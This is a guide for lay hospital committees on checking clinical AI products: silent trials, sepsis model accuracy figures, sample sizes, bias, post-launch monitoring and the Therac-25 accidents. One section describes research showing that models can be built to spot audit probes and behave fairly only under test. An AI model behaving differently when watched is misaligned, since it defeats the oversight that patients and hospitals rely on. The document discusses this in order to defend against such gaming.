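| Cryptographic proof | From cents to dollars per output, plus engineering | The mathematics, the software that checks the proofs, and the original audit | Poor for now, unless the vendor already offers it |
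| Fingerprint alone | Almost nothing | Whoever computes it | Good if the model runs on the hospital's own computers |

Cryptographic proofs require the least trust in the vendor, but a small council would need an expert to set them up, and they would probably not resolve its most urgent question. It would do better to share an auditor with other councils or hospitals. DeepMind's panel spent less than £60,000 in its first year on a security review, a legal opinion and its own secretariat, although its members were unpaid. Ten hospitals using the same product could cover a similar sum with £6,000 each.

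The check in the last row of the table is the easiest to start with. If the model's file is on the hospital's own server, a technician can compute its fingerprint in minutes with free software and compare it with the one in the audit report. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the hospital can require the vendor to state the fingerprint in writing and report every change. The vendor could not object that a fingerprint gives away its secrets, and although it could lie, doing so would breach the contract.

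## Testing a system on local patients without seeing inside it

A hospital that has checked a model's fingerprint knows which model it is running, but not how well the model works on its own patients. It can find out with a silent trial, which does not require access to the code or weights. The software scores real patients as they arrive, nobody who treats them sees the scores, and an analyst later compares the scores with the patients' outcomes.

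Good results on old records are a poor substitute for testing on local patients. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts which infants have a blocked kidney. On the original data, it gave a blocked kidney a higher score than an unblocked one 90% of the time. In a silent trial that figure was 50%, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After the team corrected for these changes, the figure rose to between 85% and 91% in two further groups of infants.

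### The steps of a silent trial

Mass General Brigham ran version 2 of Epic's sepsis model silently in its nine hospitals from March to August 2024. Dutta and colleagues reported the results. The trial illustrates most of the steps below.

1. Write the plan. The committee and the analyst agree on the condition, its definition, the threshold, the patient groups and the result that would count as a pass. If they choose these afterwards, they can make almost any product look good.
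2. Run the system unseen. The Boston model scored every adult in hospital, and the record system stored the scores without showing them to staff. Nobody changed the model during the trial.
3. Record every output, with its time and the software version. The log should also show when the system failed to produce a score.
4. Establish what happened to the patients. In Boston a database query applied three definitions of sepsis to each record, and the team read 35 randomly chosen records to check the query.
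5. Compare the two. Only scores from before the onset of sepsis count, because a later alert warns nobody.
6. Repeat the comparison for each patient group, and for each type of hospital and ward.

Permission is usually simple to get because the trial does not affect anyone's care. The ethics board in Boston did not require patients' consent. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities* describes a similar arrangement in the NHS, called shadow mode. Hospital trusts could approve the test as a service evaluation because the X-ray software had no influence on care.

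The fourth step takes the most work, and researchers often do too little of it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what had happened to patients in that hospital. No formal guidelines exist, but CANAIRI, an international project introduced in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), is writing some. McCradden wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

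### Version 1 of the sepsis model in Michigan

The best-known local test of a hospital AI product was of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reviewed 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays in total. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

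| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 (true positives, TP) | 6,128 (false positives, FP) | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 (false negatives, FN) | 29,775 (true negatives, TN) | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

An analyst can calculate all the common measures of accuracy from these four cells.

| Measure | Formula | Result in Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the share of sepsis cases that the model flags | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 843 ÷ 2,552 = 33% |
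| Specificity: the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves alone | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 29,775 ÷ 35,903 = 83% |
| Positive predictive value: the share of alerts that are right | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 843 ÷ 6,971 = 12% |
| Negative predictive value: the share of unflagged patients without sepsis | TN ÷ (TN + FN) | 29,775 ÷ 31,484 = 95% |
| Alert rate | (TP + FP) ÷ all stays | 6,971 ÷ 38,455 = 18% |

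About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model caught 22 of those and missed 44, and it also raised 159 false alarms. These figures count stays, and some of the 27,697 patients had more than one.

The negative predictive value of 95% means very little, although it looks like the best result in the table. Software that never raised an alert would have scored about 93%, because that share of stays did not involve sepsis.

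Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, ran in a hospital where only 1% of patients had sepsis, about 2% of its alerts would be right instead of 12%. A vendor's accurate figure from a large teaching hospital can therefore mislead a small hospital where the condition is less common.

Researchers often also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Version 1 had an AUC of 0.63 in Michigan. A summary from the US heart and lung institute (NHLBI), *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, reported this as "63% effective at detecting sepsis early", but at the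 threshold used in the study, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases. A committee that sees an AUC should also ask for the four cells.

### Epic's reply

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Much of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients.

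Epic objected that the researchers had set the threshold too low and had not tuned the model first. It said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. However, the researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the 1,709 cases the model missed, and would probably have caused it to miss more.

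Epic's other argument was better. Clinicians recognise many cases of sepsis by themselves, so the useful alerts are those for patients they have overlooked. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes Epic's statement that it would probably have identified them in real use. The researchers cited the same 183 as evidence of failure, because they were only 7% of all sepsis cases. (Some news reports wrongly described this as 7% of the cases that clinicians had missed.)

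Neither side disputed the count, and a lay committee could weigh it as well as anyone. The hospital would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts to reach those 183 patients, or 38 alerts for each one. Over ten months that comes to about 22 flagged stays a day across a large hospital. Whether this is worth doing depends on how long each check takes and what the nurses would otherwise be doing.

### When the score follows the doctor

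A sepsis model can look accurate because its score reflects what doctors already suspect. Suppose a doctor suspects a patient has sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, which supplies the model's inputs, and the score rises. Some hours later the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. An analyst who compares only the score with the diagnosis will count the score as a correct prediction, although the doctor suspected sepsis first. Version 1 was especially prone to this because antibiotics were among its inputs.

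Researchers at Michigan measured the effect in 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives these results:

| Scores included in the test | How often a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
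| Only before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The model was the same in all three rows, and only the cut-off time changed. The journal article *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) also reports a stricter test, which left out every score from after the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. On that test the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

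The official time of onset can also make a model look better than it is. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before the onset under Sepsis-3, the definition Epic used to train version 2. An alert four hours before that onset could still come three hours later than many doctors would have wanted.

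A committee can deal with most of this by asking any vendor or analyst how accurate the system was before staff had ordered a test or treatment for the condition.

### Version 2, from 2022 to 2026

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own records, in November 2022. In a study published in 2026, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. It did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. When both versions caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of version 2's alerts were right, compared with 7% to 14% of version 1's.

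| Health system | AUC | Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | Sensitivity if those cases count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

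The last two columns concern patients who developed sepsis within their first hour, whom the researchers excluded. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores during that hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much, and the researchers followed this advice. This is a reasonable way to test the model, but those patients got no usable warning. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. A board should ask how many patients an evaluation left out and why.

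Version 2 depends much less on doctors' suspicions. Its AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that staff often order when they suspect sepsis). The typical warning for a correctly flagged patient came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff acted, depending on the site.

The silent trial in Boston gave similar results. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 from its own tests, and Dutta and colleagues measured 0.89, so this time the model performed as well as the vendor had claimed. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but it flagged 21% of all visits and only 11% of those flags were correct. No threshold made more than half of the alerts correct.

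Their check for doctors' suspicions had mixed results. There was no significant loss of performance before blood cultures or antibiotics, but the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 before the first lactate order. The article's discussion nevertheless reports no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis.

The improvement does not help hospitals that have not upgraded. In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1. Tuttle and colleagues note that independent tests of that version had produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A committee should begin by asking which version its hospital runs and whether anyone has trained it locally. All four health systems in the 2026 study had trained version 2 locally, so their results cannot be used to predict how it performs without that training.

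### How many patients a test needs

A test on too few patients can make a bad product look good or a good one look bad. This formula gives the number of cases needed to measure sensitivity:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *n* is the number of patients with the condition needed for the test, *p* is the sensitivity the hospital expects, and *d* is the margin of error it will accept. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the hospital expects a sensitivity of 80% and accepts a margin of error of 5 percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246, patients with the condition.

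Only patients with sepsis count towards the 246, so the hospital has to follow many more admissions to find them. The table assumes that 7% of admissions involve sepsis, as in the 2021 Michigan study.

| Margin of error | Sepsis cases needed | Admissions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | About 890 |
| 5 points | 246 | About 3,500 |
| 2.5 points | 984 | About 14,000 |
| 5 points, for a group that is a tenth of patients | 246 in that group | About 35,000 |

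A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would see about 140 cases of sepsis annually, enough to measure overall sensitivity to within about 7 points. A minority group that makes up a tenth of its patients would have about 14 of those cases, giving a margin of roughly 21 points. A measured sensitivity of 80% in that group could therefore reflect a true figure anywhere from about 60% to almost 100%. The hospital would need more than 17 years to collect the 246 cases required for a margin of 5 points, and the software would probably be out of use by then.

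Sepsis can also be much rarer than 7%. The two smallest hospitals in the Boston group recorded 102 cases in 11,215 visits (0.9%) over more than five months. At that rate, reaching 246 cases would take about 27,000 visits.

A small hospital can measure false alarms much sooner. Estimating a positive predictive value of about 12% to within 5 points takes around 160 alerts, or about 900 admissions if the model flags 18% of them. The hospital could tell its board within six months how much work the alerts would create, but not yet whether the model missed more patients in one ethnic group than another.

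Small hospitals have to pool their results to answer that second question. Each one fills in the same four cells for each patient group and shares only the totals. Wong and colleagues worked in much the same way in their 2026 study, analysing each site separately and moving no patient data between sites. Ten hospitals with 2,000 admissions each would together reach 246 cases in the minority group in less than two years. If they accepted a margin of 10 points, they would need about five months.

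Pooling works only if the hospitals use the same definition of sepsis and the same version of the software. If each has trained the model on its own patients, the pooled figures average several slightly different models. An average can also hide poor performance at one hospital, so each hospital should keep its own overall figures as well. The simple formula is a guide for planning, and a statistician may recommend a more elaborate method. Dutta and colleagues used one that is designed for prediction models and accounts for more than sensitivity.

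### A claim about mammograms in New York

On 25 March 2026, several New York hospital chiefs discussed AI at a forum held by the business newspaper Crain's. Mitchell Katz of NYC Health + Hospitals said hospitals could replace many radiologists with AI if state rules allowed it. He suggested that software could read mammograms first, with radiologists checking only the abnormal ones. David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said the AI his hospitals used was "actually better than human beings". According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*, he added that for women not considered high risk, a negative result was "wrong only about 3 times out of 10,000".

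The report gives no study, product name or number of women for this figure. Two weeks later, Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) presented the phrase "better than human beings" as a statement about AI and breast cancer, although Lubarsky had been describing his own network's system.

His figure may be accurate, but it is the share of cleared women who turn out to have cancer (100% minus the negative predictive value), and most listeners would have taken it for the share of cancers that the software misses. To calculate the share of cancers missed from his figure, a committee needs to know how many of the women had cancer.

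As an illustration, take 10,000 women and suppose that the software misses three cancers among them:

| Women with cancer | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47 | 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0% |

The cancer rate in the first row is close to what screening programmes typically find, and a sensitivity of 94% would be excellent. But Lubarsky excluded women at high risk, so cancer would be rarer among the rest, and the same "3 in 10,000" would mean a lower sensitivity. In the last row, the software clears everyone and finds no cancers, but only 3 in 10,000 of its negative results are wrong. The invented mammography tool from the sample sheet performed unimpressively, missing 15% of cancers, but only 10 in 10,000 of its negative results were wrong.

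A hospital would need a large test to support such a low rate. If the true rate of missed cancers were 3 in 10,000, the chance of finding none among 10,000 cleared women would be 0.9997 to the power of 10,000, or about 5%. So a hospital that follows 10,000 cleared women and finds no missed cancers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* cases without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. With 1,000 cleared women and no missed cancers, the hospital could rule out only rates above 30 in 10,000.

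If the test finds missed cancers, it has to include even more women. If a hospital found three among 10,000 cleared women, its best estimate would be 3 in 10,000, but the true rate could be almost 8 in 10,000. To show that the rate was no higher than 3 in 10,000 despite finding three missed cancers, it would need to follow about 26,000 women.

The hospital also has to find the cancers that the software missed. If radiologists stop reading the mammograms that the software clears, as Katz proposed, a missed cancer is found only when the woman develops symptoms or has her next screening. The hospital would have to follow every cleared woman for at least a year, including those who moved to another hospital. New York councillors could reasonably ask Lubarsky how many women his network had followed, for how long, and how many cancers it found in total.

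### An accurate score for the wrong thing

The algorithm that Mathur described to New York councillors used past spending as a measure of medical need. Hospitals and insurers used this kind of score to choose patients for programmes offering extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined the algorithm at one large teaching hospital, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients.

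The score was built to predict how much patients would cost, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. It would have passed a test of that prediction alone. The researchers instead compared how ill the patients were. Among those whose scores were high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

The researchers estimated that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

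The researchers could measure the programme's racial bias without its code. They needed its scores, the patients' race, and diagnoses and test results showing how ill each patient was, all of which a hospital already has. They also had to decide that illness was the right basis for comparing patients. A committee of patients could have made that decision, because it is a judgement about what the programme is for.

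### How many hospitals test

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of about 2,400 hospitals. Of those that used predictive models, 61% said they had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in a larger hospital system were more likely to test.

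A later federal analysis of the 2024 survey found higher shares, with roughly four in five hospitals reporting checks for accuracy and three in four for bias. Hospitals may be testing more, but these surveys rely on self-reports. A hospital that ran a silent trial over several months and one that looked at 20 alerts could both answer yes. A committee should ask for the test report, with its date and the number of cases.

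### How a vendor could game a test

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues showed that AI systems could be built to cheat in a similar way. LIME and SHAP are popular tools that explain a model's decisions by feeding it many slightly altered copies of a real case. These copies often look unnatural, so a program can learn to spot them. The researchers built one that judged real people by their race but applied a harmless rule to the altered copies, and the tools reported that race hardly mattered.

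A company can also cheat by choosing which data to hand over. Fukuchi and colleagues showed in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020) that a company asked for a sample of its past decisions could pick one that looks fair but is so similar to the full set that an auditor would struggle to notice.

These are demonstrations, and none of the researchers caught a hospital vendor cheating. A silent trial also makes both tricks harder, because the patients are real and the hospital chooses them, usually by including everyone who arrives. The hospital can protect the test further with a few rules:

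- The vendor does not see the patients' diagnoses until the hospital has stored all the scores.
- The test patients are different from those used to train the model. In Boston, the training records came from early 2023 and the test patients from 2024.
- The hospital, not the vendor, decides which patients to exclude, and it writes down the reasons beforehand.
- The contract requires the vendor to supply the same version for the test and for live use.

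Less deliberate gaming is probably more common. A vendor can try five definitions of sepsis and advertise the best result without faking anything. In Boston, the same model had an AUC of 0.94 under one definition and 0.85 under another. A committee that has fixed the definition in its plan can ignore results the vendor reports under other definitions.

### What a test from outside cannot find

Some mistakes do not appear in the records. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient who dies of sepsis that nobody recognised is therefore recorded as not having had it. An alert for that patient would count as a false alarm, and the absence of one would count as correct. The hospital can uncover some of these cases by asking doctors to judge afresh whether patients in a sample of records had sepsis, including patients who died unexpectedly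 without an alert.

An analyst can also miss differences between groups if the hospital has not recorded who belongs to them. Race was unknown for 14% of the visits in the Boston trial. Few hospitals reliably record disability or the language a patient speaks at home, so at most of them an analyst could not tell whether the model worked worse for disabled patients or for speakers of a particular language.

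Local trials will usually miss rare faults too. If a fault affects one patient in 50,000, a trial with 10,000 patients has only about an 18% chance of including anyone affected. An auditor with access to the weights could search for such faults directly. Outside tests also can't show why the system fails, and their results apply only to the version and patients tested, so hospitals have to repeat the checks after launch.

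A silent trial cannot show whether the system helps patients, because nobody acts on its scores. In real use, staff might ignore a good alert, or trust a poor one so much that they stop checking for themselves. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends randomised trials to measure the effect on patients, though it acknowledges that they are expensive. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved patients' outcomes. That study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alert, but it only compared the periods before and after, and staff may also have begun to diagnose milder cases.

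A randomised test does not need to be very large. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to ordinary sepsis care or to the same care with a computer warning that also went to a pharmacist. Patients in the warning group typically received antibiotics 2.3 hours after they arrived, compared with 3 hours in the other group.

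## Monitoring after approval and the power to stop a system

A trial tests one version of a system on patients from one period. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off version 1 of Epic's sepsis model because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues described the decision in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. Wong and other researchers counted the alerts at 24 US hospitals that spring, when the software was the same but the patients had changed. They reported in *JAMA Network Open* that the share of patients who set off an alert each day had risen from 9% to 21%.

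The way staff use a system can also change. After a year with an alert, nurses may wait for it before they check a patient, or mute it out of habit. Either changes what the alert achieves, even if its scores don't drop. Vendors also update their products, sometimes without telling the hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while it gets worse in one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group of patients.

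### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

The maker of an AI medical device can ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the product by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. For example, the maker of a stroke detector might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and promise to release the new version only if it passes a fixed test.

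Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has accepted the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application for each one. This suits products that Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes as designed to evolve over time. Patients should also get improvements sooner.

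But a hospital cannot learn from a plan when the software will change or how the new version will perform on its patients. A stroke detector could pass the maker's test and still raise twice as many alerts on the hospital's older scanner. Software that the FDA does not review, such as billing tools, has no such plan. A committee should ask whether each product has a plan and which changes it allows, and then use the contract to require notice of every update.

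### A monitoring loop

The hospital needs its own way to notice a change and act on it. A committee can write the arrangement on one page.

| Part | What to decide | For a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | A few figures that the hospital can count | Number of alerts, share that are correct, and sepsis patients who had no alert |
| Limits | The value of each measure at which someone must act | Fewer than 15% of alerts correct |
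| Named person | Who watches the figures, and who covers for them | A quality nurse, with a deputy |
| Interval | How often that person reports | Monthly, but weekly after an update |
| Complaints | How staff and patients report a problem | A button on the alert, and the hospital's complaints office |
| Suspension | Who may switch the system off, and on what evidence | The chief medical officer, at any hour |

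Each measure has to be checked against the others. If the model began flagging only the most obvious cases, the share of alerts that were correct would rise while more patients went without a warning. Counting the sepsis patients who had no alert would reveal this.

*AI Governance*, from IHI, a US organisation that works on health care quality, advises hospitals to settle who has control, how staff report harm and how to escalate problems. It also suggests agreeing on the minimum benefit the hospital will accept. Lay members can judge how much is enough, and they should do so before the figures arrive, while nobody has a result to defend.

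### One bad month on a surgical ward

In this invented example, a silent trial found that 20% of a hospital's sepsis alerts were correct. The committee set two limits. If the share falls below 15% across the hospital, the vendor has to investigate. If it falls below 10% on any ward, the hospital switches the alert off there.

| | Alerts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical month, surgical ward | 40 | 8 | 20% |
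| Typical month, other wards | 160 | 32 | 20% |
| June, surgical ward | 150 | 8 | 5% |
| June, other wards | 170 | 33 | 19% |
| June, whole hospital | 320 | 41 | 13% |

The first sign of a problem came from the ward. On 9 June a night nurse pressed the report button after four alerts in one shift for patients who were recovering well from planned operations. The quality nurse logged the complaint. When she compiled the monthly figures on 1 July, only 41 of 320 alerts had been correct, which was below the hospital's 15% limit. Bad luck was an unlikely explanation, because if the true share were still 20%, the chance of 41 or fewer correct alerts would be less than one in a thousand.

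She then split the figures by ward. The surgical ward had as many correct alerts as usual, but it now also had 142 false ones. The chief medical officer switched the alert off there that afternoon, and nurses went back to checking every patient's pulse, temperature and breathing every four hours. The other wards kept the alert. Two days later the committee heard from the night nurse, confirmed the decision and wrote to the vendor.

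The vendor replied that the model was performing as designed. But the hospital's log showed an update on 2 June, and under its contract the hospital had test copies of both versions. Its data staff ran the records of June's surgical patients through each. The old version raised 42 alerts and the new one raised 150. The update had made the model treat a missing blood count as a bad sign, and patients recovering from planned surgery often don't have a blood count every day.

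The vendor restored the old version and wrote a correction. The committee had the corrected version run silently on the ward for two weeks. That was long enough to see whether the number of alerts had returned to normal, but too short to measure how many were correct. The committee also asked the vendor to warn every other hospital that had received the update.

A smaller hospital could not react to a single month's results in this way. If it had 20 alerts a month and 20% of them were correct in the long run, the monthly share would fall below the 15% limit by chance about one month in five. The hospital should combine several months of results before acting on the percentage, and rely more on complaints and sudden jumps in the number of alerts.

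A fall in the share of alerts that prove correct can be a sign of success. If a nurse responds to an alert and early antibiotics stop the infection before any organ fails, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, so the alert counts as false. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites research in which monitoring that accounted for feedback could avoid harmful decisions to retrain a model. A committee should have a clinician read a sample of the "false" alerts before it blames the software.

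### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, installed eleven in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government files.

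Older machines had mechanical and electrical safety devices that blocked a dangerous beam whatever the computer did. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which one programmer had written over several years.

In the first Therac-25 accident, at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia, a woman told the technician that the radiation machine had burned her. The clinic's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could deliver a beam without spreading it, and its engineers said it could not. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns, AECL wrote that its machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Hospital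 staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad and found that its wires did not match the stripes.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, corrected it to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain. The display also showed that the dose had been too small. She pressed the key to proceed, as she had often done after harmless stoppages, and the patient received a second burst. Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day, found nothing and suggested an electrical fault. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, the company also said it knew of no overdoses. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April, and four days later the same thing happened to another man. Both men died of their injuries.

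Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much practice, they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The fault appeared only when someone corrected the prescription within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. The company then measured a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

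Regulators had seen little of the software. The FDA had let the machine onto the market as substantially equivalent to existing products, and it learned of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. When the FDA asked for a software test plan, AECL answered that no single plan existed. In November 1985, Canadian officials had asked the company to make the machine shut down fully after certain dose errors, so that an operator could not continue by pressing a key. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

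The hospitals using the machine first met in 1986 and complained that AECL was not sharing information. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own safety device, which AECL called redundant, but the other hospitals disagreed. In January 1987 a different software fault caused a second accident in Yakima. The hospitals met again, this time with regulators from both countries. They drew up a ranked list of changes and asked for an independent evaluation of the software, a printed record of each treatment and access to the source code. AECL said that the computer lacked the memory for such a record, that an independent evaluation might not be possible, and that it would not release the code. It did adopt three of the hardware changes they wanted.

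In February 1987 the FDA had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25, its radiation therapy machine. Hospitals could still use it, with extreme caution, for a patient whose need outweighed the risk. The restriction was to last until August, while AECL added safety devices that worked independently of the software.

### What carries over to learned models

Hager found a lethal fault without access to the code because he could operate the machine and had a witness who remembered her keystrokes. A hospital's AI system should automatically record the inputs, output, time and version for every patient, so that investigators don't have to rely on memory.

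AECL later hired a consultant to inspect the code for the Therac-25's most dangerous functions. For two of them, the inspection could not give a high level of confidence, partly because the code was so complex, and AECL added independent safety devices for both. The earlier Therac-20 contained the fault behind the Tyler accidents, but the fault only blew fuses, because that machine still had protective circuits. For a sepsis model, the nearest equivalent to those circuits is a nurse who checks patients whether or not an alert appears.

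AECL also told the hospitals that no one else had a problem. They could have doubted AECL's assurances much sooner if they had told each other about their problems, so hospitals that use the same AI product should exchange incident reports directly instead of through the vendor.

The comparison has limits. The Tyler fault occurred every time someone repeated the same steps, while a learned model can be wrong about some patients even when it works as intended. One missed case of sepsis therefore proves little, and the hospital has to count how many cases the software misses. The harm is also harder to see. Radiation burns were eventually traced to the machine, but when a patient dies of sepsis after the software gave no alert, the death looks like any other death from sepsis.

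### Who keeps watch after approval

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends regular testing after launch, with more frequent checks on tools that influence clinical decisions. It also recommends that hospitals agree with vendors on how each side will report updates and faults, keep the governing board informed, and send reports of harm, without names, to an independent body that can spot patterns across hospitals.

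The guidance is voluntary and gives no numerical limits, no rule for suspending a tool and no terms for leaving a contract. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in a paediatrics journal, notes that the guidance leaves many details to hospitals and that it is unclear who pays in the United States when things go wrong. A local board can use the guidance to justify asking for a monitoring plan, but it has to set the numerical limits itself.

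Hospital committees tend to have clearer procedures for approving a tool than for monitoring it. Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* requires a unanimous vote of the voting members present, who must come from at least six of nine departments, and provides for six months of silent running before a new model enters care. It does not require anyone to check the model afterwards and has no procedure for withdrawing approval. The hospital did switch off its sepsis alert in 2020, so monitoring can happen without a charter requirement, but it then depends on who happens to be paying attention. UCLA Health says it is developing a system to evaluate tools for as long as they are in use.

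A small hospital can put monitoring duties in writing. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* (Batchelder and Dale, 2026) describes the AI committee at North Country Hospital in rural Vermont. Each tool has a named "business owner" who reports results to the committee, which reviews the tool every year and after major upgrades. The article does not mention any tool that the committee has stopped. Dale co-chairs the committee, and Batchelder's consulting firm sponsored the article.

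Surveys suggest that most hospitals do some monitoring. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that in 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI monitored it after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives 58.1% for the same year. The two figures may largely agree if the second is a share of all hospitals, since 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and 79% of those would be 56% of all hospitals.

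Neither figure measures how thorough the monitoring is. ASTP (2025), the federal office also called ONC, found that fewer hospitals monitored all or most of their models. Three-quarters said that several groups were accountable for evaluating them, so each group could easily assume that another was watching. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviews with 16 radiologists found few robust processes. Many relied on occasional manual reviews of old cases. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found little mature evidence from systems in routine care. Nobody can yet say with much confidence which kind of committee catches problems soonest.

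### Making the right to stop usable

A committee that meets once a month cannot stop a dangerous system quickly, so it should give that power to a senior clinician who is always on call, and review each decision within days. Cambridge's ordinance similarly let the health commissioner close a laboratory. One of New York's proposed bills would require a human operator who can shut a model down, but a hospital can write this requirement into a contract now.

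The contract also decides what a suspension will cost.

| Term | What to ask for | The risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 30 days' notice of each change, with test results, and the right to postpone it | Nurses discover the change first |
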